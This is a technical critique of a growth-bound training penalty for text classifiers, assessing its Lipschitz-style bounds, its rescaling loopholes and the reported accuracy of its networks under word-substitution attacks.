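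Training can enforce stability of this kind. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) derives the condition for stacked LSTM layers as inequalities on the weights and applies it to a model of a car's brake-by-wire system. A related condition in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) wouldn't be enough for a certificate, because ordinary input-to-state stability limits the size of the state but not the gap between two runs. Revay and colleagues use a different type of recurrent network that is contracting for every value of its trainable parameters, so it doesn't need the check.

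Because of contraction, a classifier that uses only the final states can hardly use the middle of a long review. Word 100 of a 200-word review is about 100 steps from the end in either direction. At a contraction rate of 0.9, less than 0.003% of its initial effect on the states remains in the final states. This is part of the reason such a model is easy to certify. Averaging the hidden states over all positions would avoid the problem, since each word would then also affect the decision through the states near it.

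### State space layers

An S4 cell is linear, so one can calculate the effect of an earlier word exactly. Substituting the state update into itself k times shows that a word k steps back affects the current output through the matrix C Ãᵏ B̃. For the current word, k is 0 and D is added to this matrix. As with a single cell, the growth bounds are the absolute values of the matrix's entries.

In the earlier example with Ã = 0.6, B̃ = 0.4, C = 2 and D = −0.1, the current word has the entry 0.7, the word before it 0.48 and the one before that 0.29. The entries add up to at most 1.9 for a text of any length, so if no word's input value changes by more than 0.5, the output changes by at most 0.95.

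Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, call such a layer stable if all the eigenvalues of Ã are less than 1 in absolute value. The responses to distant words then shrink toward zero, and their sum is finite. If Ã shrinks every vector to at most a fraction β of its length, the sum is at most ‖B̃‖ · ‖C‖ / (1 − β), up to a factor that depends on the number of inputs. A stable layer's Ã doesn't have to shrink every vector at every step, so errors may again grow for a while before they fade.

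S4 computes Ã from a continuous-time matrix A, turning each eigenvalue a of A into (1 + aΔ/2) / (1 − aΔ/2). The result is below 1 in absolute value exactly when a has a negative real part. For example, a = 1 and Δ = 0.5 give 1.67. Rácz and colleagues note that the usual parametrisation of S4 meets the stability condition.

Here one has to multiply the matrices first and take absolute values last. Suppose Ã rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, so that errors shrink by 10% per word. All four entries of Ã have an absolute value of about 0.64, and the matrix of these absolute values has a spectral radius of 1.27. Chaining the one-cell growth bounds, as for the LSTM, would therefore give a bound that grows by about 27% per word, even though the layer is stable.

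### Stacked layers and RecurJac

Most models have several layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. If M₁ and M₂ are growth bound matrices for two successive layers, then M₂M₁ is a growth bound matrix for the two combined, provided that M₂ holds on a convex set containing every output of the first layer. Lipschitz constants multiply in the same way. Both products can grow quickly with depth. For example, a block might consist of a state space layer with a total response of 1.9, followed by GELU, whose slope is at most 1.13. If the block also adds its input to its output, as many do, its factor is 1 + 1.13 × 1.9, or about 3.15. Six such blocks give a bound of almost 1,000.

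Zhang and colleagues' RecurJac algorithm reduces this growth by keeping signed bounds on each entry of the whole network's Jacobian. It applies to networks that alternate linear layers with activation functions such as ReLU or tanh. Another method first bounds the input to every activation function over all network inputs within a distance R of a given one. These bounds also limit the activation functions' slopes, and they fix the slope of any ReLU whose input can't change sign.

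The algorithm then works backwards from the output. The derivatives with respect to the last hidden layer are the final weights. One layer further back, the limits come from the sign rule described earlier for a network with one hidden layer.

From then on, the derivative with respect to each hidden unit is only known to lie in an interval. If the interval contains both positive and negative numbers, the algorithm uses the worst end of the interval and the largest slope. If the sign is certain, it can do better by fixing the unit's slope at its worst value, which the sign determines. A unit with a fixed slope is linear, so the weights before and after it merge into a single matrix. This leaves the same problem with one layer fewer, which the algorithm solves recursively.

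A small network illustrates the benefit of merging. An input x feeds two units with weight 1 each, and their slopes lie between 0.8 and 1. A third unit, whose slope lies between 0.5 and 1, takes the first unit's output minus the second's and produces the network's output. The true derivative is the third slope times the difference between the first two, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

- Multiplying the operator norms of the layers gives 1.41 × 1.41 × 1 = 2.
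- Carrying intervals backwards without merging puts the first unit's contribution between 0.4 and 1 and the second's between −1 and −0.4, so the derivative lies between −0.6 and 0.6.
- RecurJac fixes the first slope at 1 and the second at 0.8 for the upper limit. The merged weight is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the third slope is at most 1, so the limit is 0.2, which is exact. The lower limit is −0.2.

The product of norms is so loose because it assumes that every unit has its largest possible slope and that the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

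Zhang and colleagues tested RecurJac in 2018 on networks with up to ten layers that classify small images. For one random image per dataset, they computed Lipschitz constants for regions of increasing size. In small regions, RecurJac's constants were far below those of Fast-Lip, an earlier layer-by-layer method for ReLU networks. In large regions, RecurJac's constants levelled off at a value that holds for all inputs, which was still orders of magnitude below the product of the layer norms.

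They also computed how much every pixel of a handwritten digit could change before the runner-up class might score highest. The next table gives the change guaranteed to be safe, averaged over 100 images, for networks with 1,024 units per layer. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, used changes of up to 0.3.

| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
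| 3 layers | Normal | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 3 layers | Adversarial | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| 4 layers | Normal | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 4 layers | Adversarial | 0.042 | 0.074 |

The advantage is largest for the deeper, adversarially trained network, but even there the guarantee covers only a quarter of the range used in training. Computing one constant for the largest network took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip.

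These guarantees also use a refinement that would help growth bounds. Zhang and colleagues split the path into steps and bound the change over each step using the constant for the distance reached so far, rather than using the constant for the full distance R throughout. They then add up these bounds. For a² between a = 1 and a = 3, the largest slope is 6, so the simple bound is 6 × 2 = 12. With the refinement, the bound approaches the true change, 8, as the steps get smaller.

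RecurJac could handle the convolutional text classifier, because the larger of two numbers can be written as a sum of ReLUs. Taking the maximum over 198 windows would require eight rounds of pairwise comparisons, which would make the network deeper and the calculation slower. RecurJac doesn't apply to the LSTM, because its recursion requires fixed weights between the activation functions, and the LSTM's gates multiply one computed number by another.

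### The gap below a frozen BERT

In some experiments, Bouri and Saoud place a BiLSTM or a convolutional network on top of a 12-layer BERT, which produces 768 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). They freeze BERT and train only the classifier above it. The growth bound matrix starts at BERT's output, so it covers only the classifier.

With GloVe, swapping one word changes 300 coordinates by a known amount. With BERT, every output vector depends on the whole text, so one swap can change all 153,600 coordinates of a 200-token text. The shift δ in Proposition 1 is now the change in BERT's output, and the distance between the two words gives no useful bound on it. BERT normalises each output vector, which keeps the shift finite, but the resulting bound is as large for a synonym as for an unrelated word.

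Running BERT on a particular variant would measure the shift, but running the classifier on that variant would give the label directly. The word-by-word search also fails, because the shift at each position depends on the whole combination of swaps. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover word substitutions, and the accuracy that Bouri and Saoud report for BERT under attack is not certified.

*WARP* (2026) corrects a transformer's mistakes by changing the weights of an inner layer. It guarantees that the label stays the same within a radius of at least γ / (2L) around a text's inner representation, where γ is the margin that the repair enforces and L is a Lipschitz constant for the layers above. It has the same gap, because the guarantee doesn't establish how far a word swap moves that representation.

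### Lipschitz bounds for transformers

Closing the gap requires a bound for BERT itself. BERT is a transformer, a network built around attention, the step that mixes information between words. For each position, attention computes a score for every token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens. Each score is the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input, so attention becomes more sensitive as its inputs get larger.

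For example, take three tokens with one coordinate each, at −s, 0 and s, and set all the weights in the attention formula to 1. When the middle token moves, its output changes at the rate (2s² + 1) / 3, which is 1 for s = 1 and 67 for s = 10. The rate grows without bound as s increases, so attention has no Lipschitz constant or growth bound matrix that holds over all inputs.

The embeddings of a finite vocabulary lie in a bounded region, where limits do exist, and Luo and colleagues compare several. Hu and colleagues' 2024 bound contains the factor n(n + 1) for a text of n tokens, which is 40,200 for 200 tokens. Castin and colleagues' bound from the same year grows only with about the square root of n. With the region's radius and all the weight factors set to 1, it is about 55 for 200 tokens. In 2025, Yudin and colleagues derived a bound from the attention weights at a given input, but certification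 would require its largest value over all the variants and the points between them.

Even the bound of 55 is too large once the layers are stacked. Each layer adds its input to the output of attention, which raises the factor to 56. If the inputs to all 12 layers stayed within the same radius, the product of the layers' factors would be about 10²¹, without counting the other parts of each layer.

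Another approach is to train the transformer so that its bound stays small. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modify attention, remove layer normalisation and limit the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. A larger model, with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, reached 21.2% when trained on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

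A bound of 10²⁶⁴ can't certify any text, because it allows even a rounding error to change the label. It may also be far too high. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside this network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. Newhouse and colleagues calculate the bound by multiplying and adding the components' constants for simplicity, and note that tighter methods exist. Their experiments don't show how much a tighter method could lower the bound.

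Other researchers have redesigned attention. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes one version that scores tokens by their squared distance instead of a product, which gives a finite bound that gets worse as the text gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity. It also replaces layer normalisation, which can amplify small differences without limit when a token's coordinates are almost equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

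## Training a model to have small growth bounds

The bounds in the previous sections are for a network that is already trained. If they are too large to certify a text, one can calculate tighter bounds or train a different network. Bouri and Saoud train a different network, adding the growth bound matrix to the training loss so that the network learns to classify texts while keeping its derivatives small.

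### The loss

For a text with a known label, the loss is

L = (1 − β) · L_ce + β · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

L_ce is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is 0.69 for p = 50% and approaches zero as p approaches 100%. The other term is β times the sum of all entries of M, where β is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before training.

With β = 0 this is ordinary training. With β = 1 the labels don't matter, and the network can bring the loss to zero by setting the weights of its convolutional filters to zero. Every text then has the same features and gets the same label. No attack can change that label, and it is right for half of the IMDB reviews. In 2026, Bouri and colleagues dropped the factor 1 − β from the loss and added a term for second derivatives. Dropping the factor changes little, since β = 0.1 in the older loss gives the penalty the same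 weight relative to the cross-entropy as β = 0.11 in the newer one.

The growth bound matrix doesn't depend on the texts in the training batch, so the penalty needs computing only once per update. The penalty also requires no list of synonyms. Bouri and Saoud criticise most certified defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

The penalty ignores the synonyms and sums the entries with equal weight across all 300 embedding coordinates. A certificate multiplies each entry by the distance a swap moves along that coordinate, so large entries are harmless where synonyms hardly differ, yet the penalty counts them fully. Weighting each entry by a typical distance between synonyms along its coordinate would bring the penalty closer to what the certificate uses.

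### One training step

Bouri and Saoud train on batches of 64 texts. For each batch, the program looks up the embeddings, computes the logits and averages the cross-entropy over the texts. It then adds the penalty and differentiates the total with respect to each trainable weight. Adam, a standard optimiser, uses these derivatives to adjust the weights.

The embeddings, whether from GloVe or BERT, stay fixed during training. Otherwise, training could shrink the entries of M without improving the certificates, for example by multiplying all embeddings by ten and dividing the filter weights by ten. Every entry of M would fall to a tenth of its value, but synonyms would be ten times further apart and the classifier would stay the same.

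Only the cross-entropy contributes to the gradient for the classification head, because M stops at the features. The same is true of the filters' constants in the convolutional network, because they don't appear in M. Each entry of M is the largest absolute weight that a filter gives to one coordinate across its window. With 384 filters, there are 460,800 weights but only 115,200 entries if the program keeps one set per filter, so the penalty acts on a quarter of the weights at any step. Once the largest weight has shrunk to the size of the next largest, the penalty acts on both in turn.

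The derivatives of the penalty reach A, B, C, D and the step length Δ in S4. In the LSTM, they pass back through the interval calculation to the weights and biases of all four gates. A strongly negative bias can keep the output gate almost closed, which makes the hidden state barely respond to any input. All cells share the same weights, so a penalty on the last cell also changes how the LSTM processes every other word.

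A small example shows how the two parts of the loss interact. A filter reads windows of two words, with one coordinate per word, and its weights are 0.5 and −0.3. The winning window has the values 1 and 0.2, so the feature is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. There are two classes, and the head multiplies the feature by 2 to get the margin of the correct class, 0.88. The probability of the correct class is then 70.7%. With β = 0.1, the loss has these derivatives:

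| Weight | From the cross-entropy | From the penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, first word (0.5) | −0.53 | 0.10 | −0.43 |
| Filter, second word (−0.3) | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Head (2) | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so all three rise, and the penalty only slows the first one. As the classifier becomes more confident, the cross-entropy's contribution to the first filter weight's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, while the penalty's contribution stays at 0.10. With a head weight of 2, the two balance at p = 94.4%, and above that the first filter weight shrinks. With a head weight of 20, they would balance only at p = 99.4%. A larger head weight therefore weakens the penalty's effect, and the penalty does not discourage the head weight from growing.

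### The choice of β

The sum of the entries is in the thousands for the convolutional network, far above any cross-entropy, but its influence on training depends on the derivative of its term in the loss, which is β for each entry. A filter weight that sets an entry can keep growing only while its growth lowers the cross-entropy at a rate greater than β / (1 − β).

Adam complicates this because it divides each step by the recent size of that weight's derivatives. If only the penalty acts on a weight, the weight shrinks by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the value of β. The convolutional network's learning rate is 0.0001, and an epoch (one pass through the 25,000 IMDB training reviews) takes 391 steps, so the weight shrinks by about 0.04 per epoch. β mostly affects which weights the penalty can shrink, and has much less effect on how fast they shrink.

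Raising β should make the network less sensitive, but at some point it removes weights that the network needs to classify the text. Bouri and Saoud describe β as controlling this trade-off between accuracy on original texts and accuracy under attack. They measured accuracy at different values of β under PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from the dictionary WordNet. They tested the convolutional network and the BiLSTM on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted into ten topics, and S4 on IMDB alone. The effect of β differed between models, and they conclude that it needs careful tuning for each model and dataset.

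Their text and tables of training settings omit the β used for the main results, which makes those results harder to reproduce. Bouri and colleagues (2026) report that β = 0.1 worked best for a BiLSTM on IMDB when combined with the penalty on second derivatives. There is no reason to expect one value to suit every architecture, since the matrices differ in size and in how loosely their entries bound the true derivatives.

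### Penalties at the training points

Penalties on input derivatives are much older than growth bounds. In 1992, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced double backpropagation to improve accuracy on new data. It penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez used the same kind of penalty against adversarial images in 2018. In 2019, Judy Hoffman, Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida penalised the squared entries of the Jacobian of the logits.

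These methods measure derivatives at the training inputs, but a guarantee requires the largest derivative anywhere in the domain. Luo and colleagues state that for a differentiable function on a convex domain, the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the gradient's length over the domain. The largest gradient length at the training points can be far below that supremum.

A pointwise penalty can favor a steeper function. Suppose two training words lie at −0.25 and 0.25 and have different labels, and the output is tanh(kx). With k = 4, the slope is 1.68 at both words and rises to 4 at the midpoint between them. With k = 20, the slope is only 0.004 at the words but rises to 20 at the midpoint. Increasing k from 4 to 20 therefore almost eliminates the pointwise penalty while making the maximum slope five times larger. The growth bound for this function is k, so a penalty on the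 growth bound would favor k = 4.

Another weakness of penalising the gradient of the loss is that a network can reduce the penalty just by becoming more confident. With two classes, the loss gradient equals the margin's gradient times 1 − p, apart from the sign, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. At p = 99%, it is a hundredth of the margin's gradient. Hoffman and her colleagues avoid this by penalising the gradients of the logits instead.

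Sampling more points helps, but a narrow steep region could still lie between them. In 2017, Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues trained image generators with a gradient penalty at random points on the lines between real and generated images. For text, one could sample points between a review and its variants in the same way.

The growth bound, by contrast, holds at every point but can be far above any slope the network has. In the LSTM calculation, the bound was 1.07 for a derivative that never exceeds 0.70, and the gap can be much larger. The penalty then acts on weights that may be harmless, such as those of two features whose effects on the margin cancel.

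One can estimate this gap for a trained network with a numerical check from Luo and colleagues, which uses Adam to search for the input with the largest gradient. The search may miss the steepest point, so its result is a lower limit on the true maximum, while the growth bound is an upper limit. If the two are close, both are close to the true maximum. Bouri and Saoud don't report this comparison, so it isn't clear how much of their reduction is in the derivatives themselves and how much is only in the bound.

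### How much the sums fall

Bouri and Saoud trained each architecture on IMDB with and without the penalty and added up the entries of M.

| Model | Sum without the penalty | Sum with the penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 96.50 | 45.33 | 53% |
| Convolutional network | 10,475 | 4,010 | 62% |
| S4 | 7,375 | 4,219 | 43% |

The penalty clearly reduces the growth bounds. For the convolutional network and S4, the whole distribution of entries moves towards lower values, so the reduction doesn't come from a few extreme entries. The sums aren't comparable across models, because the BiLSTM's matrix covers a single cell's hidden state while the convolutional network's covers 384 features. The BiLSTM's smaller sum therefore doesn't mean it is more robust.

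If everything else stayed the same, these reductions would be large enough to certify some texts that previously failed. In an earlier example, 200 replaceable words could lower the margin by up to 4, so a text with a margin of 2.59 could not be certified. Cutting every entry by 62% would reduce that limit to 1.5, and the text would pass. But training also changes the head's weights and the margin, and Bouri and Saoud report neither.

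### Training time

They also timed training on IMDB against interval bound propagation, using a single A100 graphics processor.

| Model | Interval bound propagation, per epoch | Growth bound penalty, per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 4 min 53 s | 25 s |
| Convolutional network | 5 s | 2 s |

Training with the growth bound penalty is nearly 12 times as fast for the BiLSTM and 2.5 times as fast for the convolutional network. The table has no figure for ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much time the penalty adds.

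Much of the difference for the BiLSTM probably comes from how much each method bounds. Interval bound propagation propagates bounds through every cell for every text in the batch, and up to 512 cells must run in sequence. This bounds the logits for each text and all its variants. The growth bound calculation covers only one cell in each direction and doesn't produce a certificate for the sentence.

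Extending the penalty to the whole sentence can take little computation. If the same 128 × 128 matrix G limits how each cell passes on errors in the hidden and cell states, the program can sum the entries for all words by keeping a list of 128 numbers and multiplying it by G once per word. For 512 words, this takes about 8 million multiplications per direction and per update. However, if the bound grew by a factor of 1.32 per word, as in the one-unit cell, it would exceed 10⁶¹, which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that training normally uses. Penalizing the logarithm of the sum would avoid the overflow, but G would still need an invariant domain.

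### A smaller penalty for the same classifier

A smaller M doesn't by itself make a network more robust, as the earlier example with features divided by ten showed. In a convolutional network with ReLU, the same rescaling works for any s greater than 1. Dividing all filter weights and constants by s makes every feature exactly s times smaller, because max(0, z/s) = max(0, z)/s and max-pooling also preserves the division. Multiplying the head's weights by s, while leaving its constants alone, then restores the original logits, but the penalty is s times smaller.

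A large enough s brings the penalty of any such network arbitrarily close to zero, however fragile the network is. If the loss consisted only of the cross-entropy and the penalty, the lowest value it could approach would be 1 − β times the lowest cross-entropy that ordinary training could approach.

For the convolutional network in the table, rescaling with s = 2.6 would account for the entire fall from 10,475 to 4,010. Training tends to cause such rescaling, since the penalty shrinks the filters and the cross-entropy is free to enlarge the head. But accuracy under attack also rose, which rescaling can't explain, and the sums alone don't show how much of the fall came from rescaling.

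Growth bounds are even easier to shrink in S4, because its state has no fixed scale. In the earlier example with Ã = 0.6, B̃ = 0.4, C = 2 and D = −0.1, the entries were 0.7 for the word and 1.2 for the state. Changing B̃ to 4 and C to 0.2 makes the state ten times larger but leaves the cell's output unchanged for every text. The entry for the word is still 0.7, but the entry for the state falls to 0.12, so the sum drops from 1.9 to 0.82 without any change in the head.

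In an LSTM the trick works only approximately. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so if the cell states are small, training can shrink them further and compensate with larger weights on the hidden state and in the head. This lowers the entries for the word coordinates but hardly changes the model's behaviour.

### What weight decay can prevent

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, usually by adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Shrinking the filters lowers this term, but enlarging the head raises it, so s can't grow forever.

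How far it can grow depends on β and λ. Suppose a network has one filter weight a and one head weight u, and its predictions depend only on their product, which is 1. Rescaling then means choosing a, with u = 1/a, to minimise

β · a + λ/2 · (a² + 1/a²).

Without the penalty, the minimum is at a = u = 1. Bouri and Saoud use λ = 0.0001 for the BiLSTM and the convolutional network. With this λ and β = 0.1, the minimum is at a = 0.1 and u = 10, so the penalty falls to a tenth of its previous value while the classifier stays the same. Keeping a at 0.82 would require λ = 0.1, which is a thousand times larger. The imbalance is probably greater in the real network, because each filter has 300 entries in the penalty but only one head weight per class.

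Other parts of the training may do more to limit the drift. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam changes a head weight by only about 0.04 per epoch, and Bouri and Saoud stop training early. For S4, however, they set the weight decay to zero for A, B, C and Δ and to 0.01 for the other parameters, so nothing in the loss opposes the exchange between B and C.

### Measuring sensitivity against the margin

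A useful measure should stay the same when a network is rescaled without changing the label of any text. The margin test already contains such a measure, which is the largest possible fall in the margin divided by the margin. A text passes the test if this ratio is below 1 for every rival class. Dividing the features by s and multiplying the head's weights by s shrinks M but leaves the largest possible fall unchanged. Multiplying all logits by a constant changes the largest possible fall and the margin by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

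The network with the two-word filter shows why we need both the head and the margin. Suppose the only possible swap moves one word by 0.4, and the head has no constants.

| Version of the network | Entry of M | Head weight | Largest fall in margin | Margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Features divided by 10, head multiplied by 10 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
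| Head divided by 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.088 | 0.45 |

All three versions give every text the same label, but of the three measures, only the ratio is the same for all of them. The middle version looks ten times more robust than the others if judged by the entries of M. A measure that includes the head but not the margin would make the last version look the most robust.

One could find out whether the penalty made the networks more robust or only rescaled them by computing this ratio on the same test texts for networks trained with and without the penalty. For the BiLSTM, this would first require a growth bound matrix for the whole sentence.

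The same idea suggests a different training loss, the cross-entropy computed after subtracting the largest possible fall from the margin. In the example, the margin drops to 0.88 − 0.4 = 0.48, and the loss rises from 0.35 to 0.48. Rescaling the features doesn't change this loss, and the network can reduce it only by widening the margin relative to the limit or by scaling up logits that already pass the test. Jia and colleagues trained their networks on a worst-case loss of this kind, with limits from interval bound propagation. Another way to deal with rescaling is to fix the scale in advance, by using layers that all have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

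Computing the worst-case loss with growth bounds would require synonyms for the words in every training text and a word-by-word search through each text. Training would then depend on synonym lists and be slower.

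## What the attack experiments measured

The penalty roughly halves the sums of the growth bounds, but smaller sums don't prove that a network is harder to fool. Bouri and Saoud therefore attacked their networks and counted how often the predicted label stayed correct.

The experiments used IMDB, which has 25,000 reviews each for training and testing, and Yahoo! Answers, which has 1.4 million training questions and 50,000 test questions. Because attacks on text are slow, they were run on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset, and on 500 IMDB reviews in a separate comparison of BERT models. The experiments measured accuracy on the unaltered test texts and attack accuracy.

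### The attacks and the rival defences

Bouri and Saoud announce five attacks but name four.

| Attack | How it searches | Source of its substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Replaces one word at a time, giving priority to important words and to swaps that most lower the correct class's probability | WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms |
| GA | Keeps a population of altered texts, then mutates and recombines the most damaging ones | Counter-fitted vectors |
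| PSO | Moves a population of altered texts towards the most damaging ones found so far | HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning |
| TextFooler | Ranks words by how much deleting each one hurts the prediction, then replaces them in that order | Counter-fitted vectors |

For the networks that read GloVe vectors, the comparison includes four rival defences. Jia and colleagues train with interval bound propagation. ASCC, from Dong and colleagues, trains on attacks in the region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms. ATFL, from *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, trains on altered texts that a fast attack finds during training. SEM gives synonyms the same code before the classifier reads the text.

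### Results with and without the penalty

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and dataset | Training | Unaltered texts | PWWS | GA | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | Normal | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | Growth bound penalty | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| Convolutional, IMDB | Normal | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional, IMDB | Growth bound penalty | 90.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |
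| BiLSTM, Yahoo! | Normal | 74.7 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! | Growth bound penalty | 73.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | Normal | 72.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | Growth bound penalty | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 67.3 |

The attacks succeed on nearly every review when the network was trained normally, but fail on most texts when it was trained with the penalty. This difference is far too large to be chance, and it doesn't come from freezing the embeddings. Yang, Wang and He trained a BiLSTM normally on frozen GloVe vectors, and its attack accuracy on IMDB was still only 1.9% under PWWS, 4.0% under GA and 1.4% under PSO.

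It is less clear that growth bounds are the reason. For the convolutional network, the penalty adds up the largest absolute weight each filter gives each coordinate. This closely resembles the standard L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all the weights. Bouri and Saoud don't compare the two or try stronger weight decay, so a simpler way of shrinking weights might work just as well.

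They also claim that the penalty improves accuracy on unaltered texts. Accuracy is higher with the penalty in three of the four pairs, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, and it is 1.7 points lower in the fourth. They report one figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs. These numbers support the weaker claim that the penalty does not reduce accuracy much.

S4 benefits less from the penalty. A normally trained S4 labels 88.1% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly. With the penalty, its accuracy under attack is 49.4% for PWWS, 42.6% for PSO and 52.6% for TextFooler. These are the best results for S4 in the study, but they are well below those of the other two architectures. One possible reason is that S4's growth bounds are especially easy to shrink without changing the model's outputs.

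### BERT under TextFooler

The highest accuracy under attack in the study comes from a classifier on top of a frozen BERT. On the 500 IMDB reviews, it reaches 90.6% under TextFooler, compared with 84.4% for Text-CRS, the best competing method, and 45.3% for FreeLB++, the next best. An undefended BERT reaches 10.3%. The growth bounds start at BERT's output, so they give this classifier no guarantee against word substitutions.

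The model's accuracy on unaltered reviews is 92.1%, so it should label about 460 of 500 reviews correctly before the attack. Its accuracy under attack is 90.6%, or 453 correct labels. If both figures cover all 500 reviews, TextFooler changed only about eight correct labels to incorrect ones.

When an attack almost never succeeds against a defence, the result is worth checking, because something may be hindering the attack's search. The comparison also lacks a control that uses the same frozen BERT and classifier trained without the penalty. The undefended BERT in the table is a different model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the architecture.

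### The "certified" 84.3%

The 84.3% accuracy that Bouri and Saoud's introduction calls certified was measured under attack, as was their stated lead of about 16.7 points over interval bound propagation. Under the PSO attack, the BiLSTM reaches 84.3% with the growth bound penalty, 16.7 points above the 67.6% it reaches with interval bound propagation. The convolutional network also reaches 84.3% under PSO with the penalty, but its lead is 8.4 points because it reaches 75.9% with interval bound propagation.

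The claim therefore compares two attack accuracies under the attack that gives the largest lead. The lead is 9.3 points under PWWS and 10.0 under GA.

Bouri and Saoud report no certified accuracy for any model. They could not have derived one for the BiLSTM from the matrices they computed, because those cover only the last cell in each direction. For the convolutional network, they had everything the margin test needs, because its matrix covers the whole path from the embeddings to the features. The certified accuracy might have been low, since Proposition 1 adds up the effects of all the words even though only one window determines each feature.

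Interval bound propagation does worse in this comparison than it would if the methods were compared by certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of their test reviews for a convolutional network trained with interval bound propagation. The published results for the growth bound networks do not rule out a certified accuracy of zero.

### Where the rivals' figures come from

Bouri and Saoud appear to have copied the figures for the rival defences and for normal training. A 2022 paper by Yang, Wang and He has a table with the same five rows for the same datasets and models. All 80 numbers that the two tables share are identical to the last digit, which would be practically impossible if Bouri and Saoud had retrained the networks and attacked them again. They credit each defence to the paper that proposed it and don't cite Yang, Wang and He.

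Copying published results is common and saves a lot of computing, but the comparison is then fair only if both groups ran the attacks in the same way. The copied table also had a sixth row, which Bouri and Saoud left out. It belongs to FTML, the method by which Yang, Wang and He train embeddings to bring synonyms closer together. These are the results for the BiLSTM on IMDB with that row restored:

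| Defence | Unaltered texts | PWWS | GA | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| SEM | 86.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| ATFL | 85.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| ASCC | 84.3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| FTML | 87.2 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Growth bound penalty | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |

FTML does better than growth bounds under PWWS and GA, and worse under PSO. The gap is wider for the convolutional network on IMDB, where FTML leads by 4.8 points under both PWWS and GA. Across the two datasets, two networks and three attacks, each method does better in six of the twelve comparisons. Growth bounds are more accurate on unaltered texts in all four pairings of dataset and network, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. So the claim that the method consistently outperforms existing defences holds only against the four defences that Bouri and Saoud list.

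Even against those four, some leads are too small to mean much. With 1,000 texts, an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two such accuracies from separate samples has a standard error of about 1.9 points. On IMDB, growth bounds lead the best listed rival by 0.4 to 2.6 points under PWWS and GA, which could easily be chance, and by 8.4 and 8.8 points under PSO, which is hard to attribute to chance. On Yahoo! Answers the leads range from 3.0 to 6.7 points, and the larger ones are hard to explain by sampling alone.

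### Different synonyms for different rows

A difference in substitute words may also explain the large leads under PSO. Yang, Wang and He write that their attacks treat the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5 as synonyms. Bouri and Saoud state the same two limits, but they also write that PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet and PSO from HowNet. If they used each attack with its own dictionary, the growth bound row was measured with different substitutes from the other rows.

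The results give some support to this. Attacks that choose from the same short lists of synonyms should reduce accuracy by similar amounts, and in the copied rows they do. For the BiLSTM on IMDB, each rival's accuracies under the three attacks differ by 0.3 to 3.3 points, while those for growth bounds differ by 7.5 points. PSO is also slightly more successful than GA against each of the four rivals, but it is the least successful of the three attacks against growth bounds. A dictionary with fewer harmful substitutes for film reviews would produce this pattern. However, the growth bound accuracies on Yahoo! Answers differ by only 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

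The choice of attack and synonyms can matter more than the choice of defence. For ASCC with BERT on IMDB, Yang, Wang and He report 65.1% accuracy under PWWS, while Bouri and Saoud list 19.4% under TextFooler. The two ASCC models also differ in their training, but the 46-point gap shows that accuracy under attack means little outside the experiment that measured it.

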